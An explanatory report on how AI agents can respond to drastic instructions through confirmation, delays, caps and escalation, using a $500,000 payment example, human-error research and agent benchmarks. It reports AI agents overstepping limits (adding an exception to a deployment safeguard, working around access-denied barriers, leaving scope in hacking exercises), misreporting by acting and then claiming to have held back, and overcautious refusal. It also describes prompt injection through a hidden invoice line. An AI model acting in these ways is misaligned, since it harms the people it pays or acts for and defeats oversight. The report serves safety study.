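# Confirmation, delay, limits and escalation as alternatives to refusal when an AI agent receives a drastic instruction

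## How drastic instructions arise from slips, mistakes and malice

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through tools, such as payments, file commands or email, as well as producing text. Companies give agents work that clerks and system administrators used to do, along with the same powers, so an agent that pays invoices can also empty the account. Sometimes an agent receives an instruction that looks wrong. Obeying it may do serious harm, but refusing may block something the person needs. The agent can instead ask for confirmation, wait, do a limited part of the job or bring in somebody else. Which of these makes sense depends a good deal on how the instruction came about.

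A small company uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers, including a packaging firm that usually gets about $5,000 a month. One afternoon, the agent receives a message from the finance manager's account telling it to pay the firm $500,000 today. Three different causes could produce exactly the same message. The manager may have typed two zeros too many. She may have meant to send the full amount because she misread a quote for new machinery as a bill. Or a thief may have her password and have already changed the firm's bank details on file.

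The company and its finance manager are the agent's principals, the people or organisations whose instructions it should follow. The message is an anomalous instruction because its size is very different from what anyone would expect them to want. An odd target, time or source would also make an instruction anomalous.

The agent pays by making a tool call. Its language model writes a short structured request that names a tool and fills in the fields (payee, amount, date), and ordinary software carries out the request. The fields don't include the reason for the payment. Some tool calls can't be reversed, so any doubts about them have to be raised before the call. A bank may never recover money that the recipient has moved on, a deleted database can't be restored without a backup, and nobody can unsend an email that someone has read.

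### Slips

In *Errors in Human Performance* (1980), the psychologist Donald Norman drew the standard distinction between two kinds of honest error. A mistake is an error in forming an intention, and a slip is an error in carrying it out. The manager with the extra zeros made a slip, while the manager who misread the quote made a mistake, or in everyday language was confused. Norman applied the distinction to computer systems in *Design rules based on analyses of human error* (1983), which describes a slip as a case where the user intended the right thing but got a different result.

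The fullest account of slips is Norman's *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981), which draws on roughly 1,000 incidents, 200 of them from his own collection. Norman's theory is that a practised person specifies only the top level of an action, such as "drive home". This activates a set of learned routines, each of which runs when its conditions arise, mostly without attention. Slips occur when the wrong routine starts, or when the right one starts at the wrong moment or not at all. Norman suspected in the 1980 report that skilled people slip more than beginners, so a user's long experience is no reason for an agent to rule out a slip.

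In a capture error, a strong habit takes over from a similar but rarer sequence. Norman's classic example, from William James, is a man who goes upstairs to change for dinner and ends up in bed. *Safety*, a set of teaching notes from Calvin University, gives an example from the text editor vi, where one command saves a file and a slightly longer one saves it and quits. Users who mean only to save sometimes type the longer one. Similarly, an engineer who ends most days by telling an agent to wipe and rebuild the test database could type the same instruction out of habit on a day when she wants the data copied first.

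In a description error, a person performs the right action on the wrong object because their mental description of the target is too loose to distinguish it from something similar. One person in Norman's collection threw a dirty shirt into the toilet instead of the laundry basket. A user makes the same error by asking an agent to delete "clients-active" when they mean "clients-archive".

Mode errors are actions that would suit a different situation from the actual one. Norman describes an experimental text editor in which typing "edit" in command mode destroyed the whole manuscript and then the means of undoing the damage. Johnson (2001), in the university lecture *Error*, describes a junior trader who sold real German bond futures, believing the screen was for training. Similarly, a user might tell an AI agent to pay everyone a million dollars, to see what happens, believing the agent is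 working on a practice copy of the payroll.

Mode errors are hard to classify as slips or mistakes. The trader acted on a false belief, which sounds like a mistake, but Norman's 1981 classification lists such errors as slips. In practice, an agent needs to know whether one plain fact would change the person's mind. Being told "This is the live market" would have stopped the trader at once, so the agent can treat a mode error as a slip.

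Norman's catalogue also includes data-driven slips, in which something a person sees gets into the action. A man assigning a visitor to a room went to phone the department secretary, whose number had been his own for four years, and dialled the room number instead. A manager with invoice number 500000 open on the screen could likewise enter that number as the payment amount.

### Lapses and mistakes

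James Reason, another psychologist, separates failures of memory, which he calls lapses, from slips. His chapter *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* illustrates the scheme with medical examples. A physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip, and a nurse who gives a dose late has had a lapse. Reason divides mistakes into rule-based ones, as when a physician uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic dose for a patient with kidney problems, and knowledge-based ones, as when a junior doctor does not know that such patients need an adjustment.

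Lapses can make an instruction drastic by leaving something out. Someone who means to write "Delete the customer records for accounts closed before 2020" but forgets the last five words has asked for every customer record to be deleted. Reason reports that omissions are the most frequent kind of error, since a step can be left out when planning, remembering, carrying out or checking a task.

He also warns against a "false symmetry" between the cause of an error and its effect. Terrible results often come from ordinary absent-minded slips, but managers, journalists and lawyers tend to assume a monumental blunder was behind them. The damage that erasing a live database would do is therefore poor evidence of whether the person who ordered it intended sabotage.

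### How often people notice their own errors

Reason writes, in a passage quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, that mistakes are "much harder to detect" than slips. The original figures mostly support this, though less clearly than the quotation suggests. *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain* (Alexander, 1998) collects several of them. In a 1984 experiment by Carl Martin Allwood, sixteen people thought aloud while solving two statistics problems. They caught 87% of their execution errors, which correspond to slips, and 52% of their errors in choosing a solution method, which correspond to mistakes.

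In a 1987 study by Rizzo and colleagues, also in Alexander's review, sixteen people worked with a database. They made 1,277 errors and noticed 1,097 of them. In one set of tasks, they missed similar shares of each type of error, with 16% of slips and lapses, 14% of rule-based mistakes and 18% of knowledge-based mistakes going unnoticed. In the other set, they missed far more of their knowledge-based mistakes (32%) than of their slips and lapses (5%) or rule-based mistakes (6%).

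There is still good reason to expect a gap. Blavier, Rouy and colleagues (2005) explain in *Prospective issues for error detection* that people can check a slip against their own intention, whereas a mistake matches the plan and only its outcome can expose it. They cite work by David Woods in 1984 in which operators easily caught their own errors of execution but needed an outsider to catch errors of diagnosis. They also report a seemingly contrary result from 1997, in which observers spotted other people's mistakes more easily than their slips. The two findings are compatible because the first concerns people detecting their own errors and the second concerns observers. An agent reading an instruction is also an observer, which is encouraging, but the human observers did best when they were experts in the field.

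Alexander's own data, from 245 airline incident reports, showed a different pattern. Pilots caught 14% of their own slips, 26% of their lapses and 19% of their mistakes, counting only cases where the source of detection was clear. The differences were not statistically significant, and air traffic control caught more than half of each type. In one slip, a captain correctly understood a clearance to 8,000 feet but accidentally entered 3,000. Slips that pilots fix within seconds rarely become incident reports, so these figures are weak evidence about slips in general. They may be the better guide for agents, though, because any error in an instruction that reaches an agent is also one its author didn't catch right away.

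Alexander also describes a 1962 hospital study in which an observer recorded 93 medication errors by nine nurses, who noticed none of them.

How people notice errors matters as much as how often, because noticing an error from its outcome is too late if the tool call was irreversible. Sellen's *Detection of Everyday Errors* (1994) examines nearly 600 slips and mistakes from a diary study. In her 1990 figures for 75 people, as Alexander reports them, the outcome revealed 39.5% of the errors and the action itself only 11.2%. A diary contains only errors that somebody noticed, so it cannot show how many went unseen. Allwood and Montgomery's *Detection of errors in statistical problem solving* (1982) is more hopeful. Its subjects caught only 25 of 56 errors, but they most often did so by seeing that a calculation had produced an extreme value, and the $500,000 stands out for the same reason.

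These figures come from people doing sums, flying aircraft or giving out medicine, so applying them to people instructing an AI agent is an inference.

### Three routes of malice

A malicious instruction is one meant to cause harm, and it can reach an agent in three ways.

The principal may be hostile. A finance manager who plans to leave the country with the company's money has her own account and password and legitimate authority over payments, so checking her identity won't stop her.

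An outsider may have taken over an authorized user's account, through a stolen password or an unlocked laptop. The account's authority is still genuine, but the wrong person is using it. The outsider can also read the user's old messages and copy their style.

An attacker may also use prompt injection, which doesn't require access to the account. The attacker plants instructions in material that the agent will read, such as an email, a web page or a supplier's invoice. A language model receives its principal's orders and the contents of a document as one stream of text, so it can mistake a sentence in the document for an order. In the packaging firm's case, the manager might ask the agent only to pay the month's bills, but one invoice might include a line, printed in white on a white background, stating that a balance of $500,000 is due today.

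### Why the origin is hard to see and why it matters

An agent can seldom tell from an instruction's wording whether it came from a slip, a mistake or malice. If someone types "$500,000" instead of "$5,000", nothing in the number shows that the extra zeros were an accident. Honest managers in a hurry write strange sentences, and competent attackers write plausible, ordinary ones. Norman found that most slips have several causes at once, so even the person who wrote the instruction may not know what went wrong.

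If an agent asks whether a manager really wants to pay $500,000, what the question achieves depends largely on whether the instruction came from a slip, a mistake or malice.

A user who gave the wrong figure by a slip can correct it, because she still has the right one in mind. Norman records a speaker who said "badminton" and realised he had meant table tennis when a puzzled listener repeated the word. But another of his speakers, driving a van, asked his passenger to adjust the window when he meant the mirror. When the passenger asked what he should do, the driver repeated the request, and they went through several frustrating rounds of this. Norman explains that the driver was checking whether he had said the word clearly, rather than whether it was the right word. People can also answer a question by habit. UXmatters' *Designing with the Mind in Mind* (2020) lists an example of this as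 a capture slip, in which someone clicks Yes without thinking when a program asks whether to close an unsaved document.

If the person who gave an instruction made a mistake, she will often confirm the instruction when asked, because she believes the company owes the money and the agent's question gives her no reason to doubt that. To notice the mistake, she needs a new fact or a colleague who knows the contract.

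An attacker who is asked to confirm an instruction will always say yes, so confirmation helps only if the question reaches someone else. If a thief has taken over a manager's account, the thief will approve a payment in the same chat, but a call to the phone number on file may reach the manager. If the instruction was planted in an invoice, the agent can ask the manager in the chat, and she can say she never requested the payment, provided the agent doesn't look for her answer in the invoice. If the manager herself is malicious, contacting her by any channel won't help, and only another person can stop the payment.

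### The responses between obeying and refusing

O'Reilly's *Well-known User-Interface Design Rules* summarizes Norman's 1983 advice to designers, which includes making systems insensitive to errors because people will make them regardless. An agent that silently carries out each instruction at once is as sensitive to error as a system can be. Refusal is the opposite extreme, and a graded response is anything in between.

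| Response | What it is | The $500,000 payment |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | A pause in which a person must approve a stated action before it happens | The agent states the payee and the sum, and pays only if the manager approves |
| Cooling-off delay | A fixed wait before an action takes effect, during which someone can cancel it | The agent schedules the payment for noon tomorrow and tells the manager how to stop it |
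| Magnitude cap | A ceiling on how much one action, or all actions in a period, may change | The agent can send no more than $20,000 a day |
| Rate limit | A ceiling on how fast the agent may act | If the order arrives as a hundred transfers of $5,000, the agent sends one an hour |
| Escalation | Passing the decision to someone other than the person who gave the instruction | The agent puts the payment to the company's owner |

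Caps and rate limits can be soft or hard. A soft limit triggers a warning, but the person who sees it can override the limit. That person can't override a hard limit, so it hinders a thief but also inconveniences an honest manager with a real $500,000 bill to pay. A company can also write a confirmation policy that specifies in advance which of the agent's actions need a person's approval.

Confirmation covers two situations that are easily confused. In most current products, the agent chooses an action, such as a command to run on a computer, and a person checks the agent's judgement by approving or rejecting it. When the agent queries the $500,000 payment, the manager has to check her own judgement, and she starts out believing that she has already decided.

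## Recognising an instruction that should be questioned

An agent will question the $500,000 payment only if something about it stands out. The amount does, because it is a hundred times the packaging firm's usual bill. But if a thief had asked for $6,000, the amount would have looked normal, and the agent would have needed another reason for doubt, such as the recent change to the firm's bank details.

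### Warning signs

Five signals can make an instruction worth questioning. Ordinary software can check part of each signal with a fixed rule, but the agent's language model or a person has to judge the rest.

| Signal | What a fixed rule can check | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Size against past behaviour | Whether a payment is more than, say, ten times the supplier's largest so far | Whether there is a good reason for an unusual amount |
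| Reversibility | Whether the tool deletes or sends anything, and whether a backup exists | How much harm would remain after an attempt to undo it |
| Conflict with earlier instructions | Whether the action breaks a spending limit or involves an unapproved supplier | Whether the person has changed their mind or forgotten |
| Fit with the task | Whether the tool belongs to the agent's job at all | Whether this step helps with what the person is trying to do |
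| Source | Which account, file or web page the text came from | Whether the account's owner is really the one writing |

Size is the easiest signal to check, but a size threshold requires a history to compare with. It doesn't help with a supplier's first bill, and anyone who knows the threshold can stay just below it.

Irreversibility makes the other signals more important, though it isn't suspicious in itself, since an agent may routinely send emails that can't be recalled. A developer can record in advance which tools change anything. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether agents know when to hold back, sorts 541 tools this way. Of these, 176 change something, for instance by sending an email or deleting a file, while the rest only look things up or check them.

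An instruction that conflicts with an earlier one may only mean that the person has changed their mind. Liu and colleagues exclude such cases from their test's category of contradictory instructions. A user who tells the agent to ignore the usual policy and send a message has a "coherent, if unusual, preference", and an agent that balked at every such override would refuse too often.

The conflict is more worrying if the person may not know about the earlier rule. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, describes a simulated coding task in which a user asked Astra to make emergency changes and deploy them from an unreviewed branch, a copy of the code that nobody had checked. A safeguard allowed deployments only from the main branch. Astra added an exception to the safeguard and then tried to deploy. The user may have wanted this or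 may have forgotten that the safeguard existed, and Astra could have found out by asking.

Whether an instruction fits the task is the hardest signal to reduce to rules, because a developer would have to list every action that suits every task. Deleting the customer table makes sense when a company is shutting down a service, but not when the agent is correcting a typo in an invoice. Rules work better for agents with narrow jobs, such as one that only pays suppliers and so has no reason to delete anything.

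Software can track where text came from, so a rule could block any payment that no user requested. But an agent that pays bills has to take the amounts from invoices, so it can't ignore documents altogether. Checking which account sent a message also won't catch a thief who has the manager's password.

### What a cheap fixed check catches

Coding agents constantly write shell commands, which are lines of text that tell a computer to run a program. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) measured how many faulty commands a simple program can catch before they run.

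The program tests whether the command's syntax is valid, whether the tool it names exists on the computer, and whether, according to its help pages, that tool accepts the options given. Althoubi tried it on 9,930 commands for 482 tools. Of these, 1,986 were valid commands from a human-maintained collection. The other 7,944 contained a deliberate error, split equally among nonexistent tools, broken syntax, invalid long options and invalid short options.

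The program caught 95.8% of the faulty commands and raised a false alarm on 10.0% of the valid ones, usually in less than three milliseconds per command. The checks on syntax and tool names caught every error of those types, which made up half of all the errors, and never flagged a valid command. All 198 false alarms came from real options that the program had failed to find in the help pages.

When Althoubi made the program ignore the most ambiguous kind of option, false alarms fell to 7.0%. The program still caught just as many errors, but this was guaranteed because none of the deliberate errors involved that kind of option. Althoubi suggests blocking a command only for bad syntax or a missing tool, and warning when an option looks wrong. False alarms would be a bigger nuisance in practice than in this test, because four-fifths of the test commands were faulty and most real commands are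 not.

Althoubi makes clear that the program doesn't judge whether a command is a good idea. A correctly typed command to erase the live database passes every check. The program also looks for errors that an agent makes when writing a command, so it would miss a manager's two extra zeros, which still produce a valid payment. A rule that flags large payments can catch that mistake, but somebody has to choose the threshold, and any choice will miss some errors and flag some correct payments.

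Althoubi's other experiment tested how often edits hit the wrong target when a code file had changed slightly since the agent read it. Edits that gave line numbers silently changed the wrong lines 99.1% of the time when the file had shifted by a single line. Edits that quoted the exact text to replace never did this, because they failed visibly if the text wasn't there. Of the edits that named a function, 12.7% changed a different function with the same name. By the same logic, an agent should be warier of "delete rows 40 to 52" than of "delete the rows for Acme Ltd", which does nothing if no such rows exist.

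### Matched pairs in AgentAbstain

Many problems with instructions are not covered by any written rule. To see whether agents notice them, Liu and colleagues tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail of the instruction, the data or the tools, and the agent should go ahead with one task but abstain on the other. Abstaining means declining or asking a question instead of carrying out the action at issue. Refusing and asking for confirmation count equally, so the scores don't show whether an agent chose the better of the two.

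The agents worked in 42 simulated environments, with tools for tasks such as sending email and transferring money. Software checked which tools each agent had used, and a language model judged its final message. The versions in which the agent should abstain cover eight situations. The last column below shows the 17 models' average scores.

| Reason to hold back | Example | Pairs handled correctly |
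|---|---|---|
| Missing information | "Send the patient's record", without naming the patient | 51% |
| Ambiguous action | "Clean up my Gmail", which could mean archive, delete or unsubscribe | 39% |
| Contradictory instruction | Book a flight *from* Paris on the day the user travels *to* Paris | 33% |
| High stakes without justification | Post the user's salary details to a company-wide channel | 36% |
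| Inadequate tools | Convert a file to a format that no tool can write | 67% |
| Tool failure | One step of four always fails, and there is no way around it | 56% |
| Conflicting evidence | The user says the meeting is at 2 pm and the calendar says 3 pm | 28% |
| Emerging risk | A danger comes to light only after the agent has begun | 55% |

Liu and colleagues define an agent's paired accuracy as the share of pairs in which it handles both the safe and the risky version correctly. An agent that always acts scores zero because it gets every risky version wrong. An agent that always asks also scores zero, because it never gets the safe version done. An agent that acts at random with probability *p* gets both versions right with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than 25%. To do better, an agent has to respond to the detail that differs between the two versions.

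Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 59.5%, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. The average score was 45.7%. On average, the models got 80.6% of the safe versions right, but only 59.1% of the risky ones. The details clearly affected their decisions, since an agent that acted 80.6% of the time regardless of the details would have held back in only 19.4% of the risky versions.

Of the two leading models, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 90.5% of the safe versions and 65.4% of the risky ones right, while Claude Opus 4.7 got 76.5% and 79.0%. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that was right more often when it should have held back than when it should have acted.

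Models that completed the safe version of a task were no more likely, and perhaps slightly less likely, to abstain from the risky version. Newer versions of Claude and Gemini improved mainly at abstaining, while newer models in the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families got better at acting and worse at abstaining.

The high-stakes category comes closest to the $500,000 payment. It covers drastic, irreversible requests where nothing indicates that the user has thought about the consequences, and the right response is to point out the risk and ask for confirmation. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best here too, handling 53.3% of pairs correctly, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did worst, with 6.7%. When Claude Opus 4.7 had completed the safe version of a request, it held back on the risky version 77.5% of the time, compared with 60.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But their scores imply that Claude completed only about 62% of the safe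 versions, compared with about 89% for Gemini.

If a manager has misread a quote as a bill, the agent can find out by opening the document. But models handled pairs with this sort of conflicting evidence correctly only 28% of the time, which suggests they can't be relied on to catch such mistakes.

Agents also seemed to give little weight to whether an action would change anything. The judge counted 63.0% of responses as refusals or questions when the task was to change something, and 62.0% when it was only to produce information.

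Some agents noticed the problem too late. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. When the warning sign appeared only during the work, 74% of the failures happened after the agent had seen it in a tool's output. Three models (GPT-OSS 120B, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) tried to transfer $5,000,000 from a simulated bank account and failed only because the account didn't hold enough money.

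In 2.6% of the risky runs (115 runs), the agent went ahead and then claimed to have held back. GPT-5.1 did this in 10.1% of the risky tasks that involved changing something, and GPT-5.2 in 8.6%. This is worse than an ordinary failure, because a manager who reads that no money has left the account has no reason to ring the bank. In another 17.8% of runs, the agent did no harm but never said clearly that it was holding back, leaving the user unsure what happened.

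Each model tried each task only once, so gaps of a few points between models mean little. Language models wrote the tasks, but three people checked a sample of 100 pairs and rated between 94% and 98% of them as well designed. Liu and colleagues didn't give the test to people, so the results don't show how a careful clerk would score. They also left out prompt injection and tested only models from May 2026 or earlier.

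### Tests with a written confirmation policy

OpenAI's models do much better on the company's own tests of confirmation. OpenAI trains them to follow a confirmation policy, which it includes with their other standing instructions and developers can adapt. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports how well the three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, asked for confirmation while operating a computer. On a scale where 1 is perfect, they scored 0.98 to 1.00 on financial transactions, 0.98 to 0.99 on high-stakes communication and 0.93 to 0.94 on a general set of confirmations. OpenAI doesn't report alongside these scores how often the models asked needlessly, so they may ask too often.

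The same card includes a test that depends more on the model noticing changes. Testers add a user's changes to the files the model is working on, and the model has to do its task without overwriting them. Sol, the most capable of the three models, scored 0.83 for avoiding overwrites, slightly below the 0.88 of its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Both scored only 0.44 when they also had to finish the task correctly.

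OpenAI ran workplace tests of GPT-6 Astra with and without the policy, so the results show what the policy adds. The agents used realistic email, messaging, sales and project software. The testers set traps, such as ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, but every task could be completed safely. The table shows how often Sol and Astra caused each kind of unintended outcome.

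| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorized message to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

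The policy cut Sol's unauthorized transactions by four-fifths but its data leaks by only a little over a third, probably because a payment is easy to recognise, whereas the harm in sharing a file depends on what it contains and who will see it. Astra had less room to improve because it made far fewer errors without the policy. OpenAI had trained Astra to take care with consequential actions, so it may already have had some of the caution that Sol got from written rules.

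On an internal benchmark of difficult business tasks, OpenAI found that Astra caused unintended outcomes 89% less often than Sol and 74.7% less often than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Some of Astra's good behaviour may be a response to being tested. In a simulation of coding work, its reasoning showed that it recognised the test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. OpenAI has since released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* in November 2026.

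Some models were tested both ways, so better models do not explain the gap between these results and AgentAbstain's. OpenAI gives GPT-5.5 a perfect score for confirming financial transactions, yet the model handled only 43.3% of AgentAbstain's high-stakes pairs correctly. GPT-5.2 also had a perfect score for financial confirmations, but was among the models that most often acted and then claimed not to have. The versions and settings may have differed somewhat, but hardly enough to explain the gap.

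The tasks are a better explanation. With a confirmation policy, the agent only has to recognise that it is about to make a purchase or send a certain kind of message. In AgentAbstain, it has to notice the relevant detail, such as a calendar entry or a missing name, without being told what to look for. The scoring also differs, because AgentAbstain penalises an agent for holding back when it should act, while OpenAI's workplace figures count only harmful outcomes.

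OpenAI's workplace tests also mostly concern agents that do more than the user wanted, whereas in the $500,000 case the user did ask for the payment. A policy of confirming every payment would still make the agent stop, but it would stop in the same way for the usual $5,000, so the confirmation request alone would not alert the manager to the extra zeros. To alert the manager, the agent has to notice that the amount is odd and say so.

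### Recognising a problem and acting anyway

An agent may notice a problem and still go ahead. In AgentAbstain, GPT-5.4 read out a label marking a document as confidential and embargoed, and then produced the protected content. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made unauthorized $500 transfers after acknowledging that the tool for verifying them was missing.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAYS BLOCK, STILL ACTS*, looked for the cause inside three models from the Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families, whose internal workings researchers can inspect. For the same workplace scenarios, each model had to label a proposed action ALLOW or BLOCK and, separately, choose between several tool calls. All three sometimes labelled an action BLOCK and still preferred it to the alternatives.

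Chen and colleagues found evidence against one possible explanation, that the model loses track of the danger by the time it chooses. They trained a simple classifier to tell permitted actions from forbidden ones, based on a model's internal activity while it was judging them. The classifier still worked on the activity while the model was choosing, with best scores ranging from 0.76 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

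They then altered the internal activity directly and found that the information it contained had little influence on the model's choice of action. Changes that pushed the label strongly towards BLOCK hardly affected which action the model preferred. At the standard strength, their effect was between 1.0% and 3.6% of the effect of changes aimed at the choice itself.

These models have between 24 and 32 billion parameters, which is small for 2026, and Chen and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to a tool call without letting it run freely as an agent. In the Mistral model, an intervention that flipped the label from one verdict to the other strongly shifted the preference. Changing a model's verdict can therefore affect its preference, although making the model surer of a verdict it has already reached may do little.

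Larger models sometimes behave similarly in simulations. In tests that OpenAI published with Astra's results, the UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions, such as attacking open-source projects unrelated to the exercise. In a subset of runs likely to bring out this behaviour, its reasoning always considered what was in scope, but it often went out of bounds anyway. It often asked the user for permission, but sometimes carried on after receiving only automated replies. When the instructions explicitly ruled out internet access, it took malicious actions in only 2 of 500 runs, so a stated rule made a large difference here too. Astra frequently suspected that the exercise was a simulation, which makes it hard to know what it would do on a real network.

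Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that the model's internal activity indicates it is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. Other failures begin when a model does not recognise its situation. Anthropic investigated a series of cybersecurity incidents and found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet.

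Even an explicit warning doesn't always stop an agent. OpenAI tested what models do right after they hit a barrier such as an "access denied" error. Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%, though most of the situations were low-stakes.

A developer can put the check in front of the tool instead of relying on the model's restraint. Liu and colleagues describe a design by Victor Ojewale and Suresh Venkatasubramanian in which a checkpoint blocks a tool call if the instruction is incomplete, something remains unverified or the agent lacks the authority to act. The agent then has to ask for clarification, carry out a limited check or hand the matter over. With this checkpoint on the payment tool, the $500,000 would stay in the account until someone had dealt with the doubt, even if the language model tried to send it.

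## Weighing the cost of asking, waiting, limiting and refusing

Once the agent has noticed that $500,000 is an unusual amount, it can choose a response by comparing expected costs. The expected cost of a response is the average loss it would cause if the same situation came up many times.

### The comparison

Let *p* be the chance that the instruction is not what the principal wants, *L* the loss if the agent carries out such an instruction, and *V* the value lost if the agent refuses one the principal does want. Let *c* be the burden of asking, mostly the person's time, and *q* the chance that asking catches an error when there is one.

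| Response | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Act | *pL* |
| Ask | *c* + *p*(1 − *q*)*L* |
| Refuse | (1 − *p*)*V* |

An agent that asks loses *c* every time, plus any loss that the question fails to prevent. Asking is therefore better than acting without asking when *pqL*, the average loss that the question prevents, is greater than *c*.

Because *q* differs so much between slips, mistakes and malice, *p* has to be split by origin. The numbers below are invented. Suppose *L* is $500,000, *V* is $10,000 (late fees and a damaged relationship with the supplier) and *c* is $5.

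| Origin | Chance | *q* | Chance of getting past the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | 1.4% | 0.8 | 0.28% |
| Mistake | 0.5% | 0.3 | 0.35% |
| Malice | 0.1% | 0 | 0.10% |
| Total | 2.0% | 0.635 (average) | 0.73% |

Acting costs 2% of $500,000, or $10,000. Refusing costs 98% of $10,000, or $9,800. Asking costs $5 plus 0.73% of $500,000, or $3,655. It is much cheaper than either, even though it misses more than a third of the errors.

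Asking also changes which errors are left. Before the agent asks, 70% of the bad instructions are slips. Of the bad instructions the manager confirms, only 38% are slips, and the rest are mistakes and malice. Asking her again would catch few of the mistakes or malicious instructions, but another person might catch them. If a call to the company's owner cost $50 and caught 60% of the remaining errors, the total expected cost would fall to about $1,500.

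### When each response wins

Changing the numbers changes the answer.

| Situation | Act | Ask | Refuse | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | $10,000 | $3,655 | $9,800 | Ask |
| The usual $5,000 bill (*p* = 0.1%, *V* = $1,000) | $5 | $6.83 | $999 | Act |
| Five times as likely to be wrong (*p* = 10%) | $50,000 | $18,255 | $9,000 | Refuse |
| A real bill could easily wait (*V* = $1,000) | $10,000 | $3,655 | $980 | Refuse |
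| The whole 2% is malice (*q* = 0) | $10,000 | $10,005 | $9,800 | Refuse |

With the original stakes and mix of origins, paying is cheapest only if *p* is below about 1 in 63,500. Asking is cheapest from there up to 5.2%, and refusing is cheapest above that. If the agent couldn't ask, it would switch from paying to refusing at 1.96%, so a tiny change in its suspicion near that point would reverse its decision.

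In the malice row, refusing costs only $200 less than the next cheapest response, and paying would be the cheapest of the three if the chance of malice were 1% instead of 2%. The agent would do better to find a question with a higher *q*, such as one asked by calling the phone number on file.

The same formula applies to waiting, with the cost of paying late in place of the cost of asking, and *q* as the chance that somebody notices and cancels in time. A delay can expose problems that a question to the manager can't, for instance if the real manager discovers that someone has been using her account.

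A cap reduces *L*. If the agent can send only $20,000 a day, the expected loss on the first day is 2% of $20,000, or $400, plus whatever a partly paid bill costs. But the cap only helps if somebody checks the payment before the next instalment goes out. Otherwise the agent will send the whole $500,000 in 25 days.

Being able to undo an action also reduces *L*, which makes asking less valuable. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes an assistant that compares the benefit of asking a question now with the benefit of the user correcting it later. A later correction will usually fix a wrongly renamed file, but it probably won't recover money transferred to a thief.

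### False alarms when bad instructions are rare

Most instructions are fine, so even a good detector of bad ones will raise mostly false alarms. This is why *p* can be as low as 2% even for a payment a hundred times the usual size.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company gives its agents 10,000 payment instructions, of which 10 are wrong. A detector flags 90% of the wrong ones and 5% of the proper ones. It flags 9 wrong payments and about 500 proper ones, so a flagged payment has only a 1.8% chance of being wrong.

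Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured the same effect in software that looks for signs of prompt injection in the record of an agent's tool calls. One of their detectors would rank a hijacked session above a harmless one 87.9% of the time. They calculated that if 2% of sessions were hijacked, then out of 1,000 sessions the detector would flag about 15 of the 20 hijacked ones and 188 of the 980 harmless ones, or 12.2 false alarms for every hijacked session it caught.

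This problem tends to be hard to see in published tests. In the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share. The proportion of real alarms also depends on the kind of harmless session. It would be 11.7% for the detector if all the harmless sessions were ordinary, but 3.9% if they were all hard to distinguish from harmful ones. For a monitor that used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to judge each action, 32% of alarms would be real on one benchmark and 5.4% on another.

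These detectors examine an agent's actions, while an agent that doubts a payment is examining a person's instruction. The same arithmetic applies to both, and it strongly supports graded responses. In the invented company, refusing every flagged payment would block 500 proper payments to stop 9 bad ones. Asking about every flagged payment would cost about $2,500 and, with the average *q* from the example, catch between five and six errors. Asking is worthwhile if the average bad payment loses more than about $450.

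### Horvitz on acting, asking and doing nothing

This way of choosing goes back at least to 1999, when Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, described a Microsoft program called LookOut. LookOut read each email the user opened and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule a meeting. It could then open the calendar and fill in an appointment, ask whether the user wanted this, or do nothing.

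Horvitz assigned a value to each outcome, such as opening the calendar when the user didn't want it. The expected value of each option, plotted against the probability that the user wants the service, is then a straight line. The best option at any probability is the one whose line is highest, and the points where the lines cross give two thresholds. LookOut did nothing below the lower one, asked between the two and acted above the upper one. For the $500,000 payment, the agent would refuse if it were less than 94.8% sure that the company wanted the payment, and pay without asking only if it were more than 99.998% sure.

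The thresholds depend on the circumstances. An unwanted interruption does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so LookOut would need a higher probability that the user wants help before acting. If the user is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, so the threshold falls. Users could also set the two thresholds themselves.

Horvitz recommended "doing less" but doing it correctly when a program is unsure. If LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it displayed the whole week and let the user choose. If the user didn't answer its question, LookOut removed the question and took no action. That is also a sensible default when a question about a payment goes unanswered.

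At worst, LookOut could open a calendar the user didn't want. It was also guessing at a wish the user hadn't expressed, while the payment agent has an explicit order and must decide whether to doubt it.

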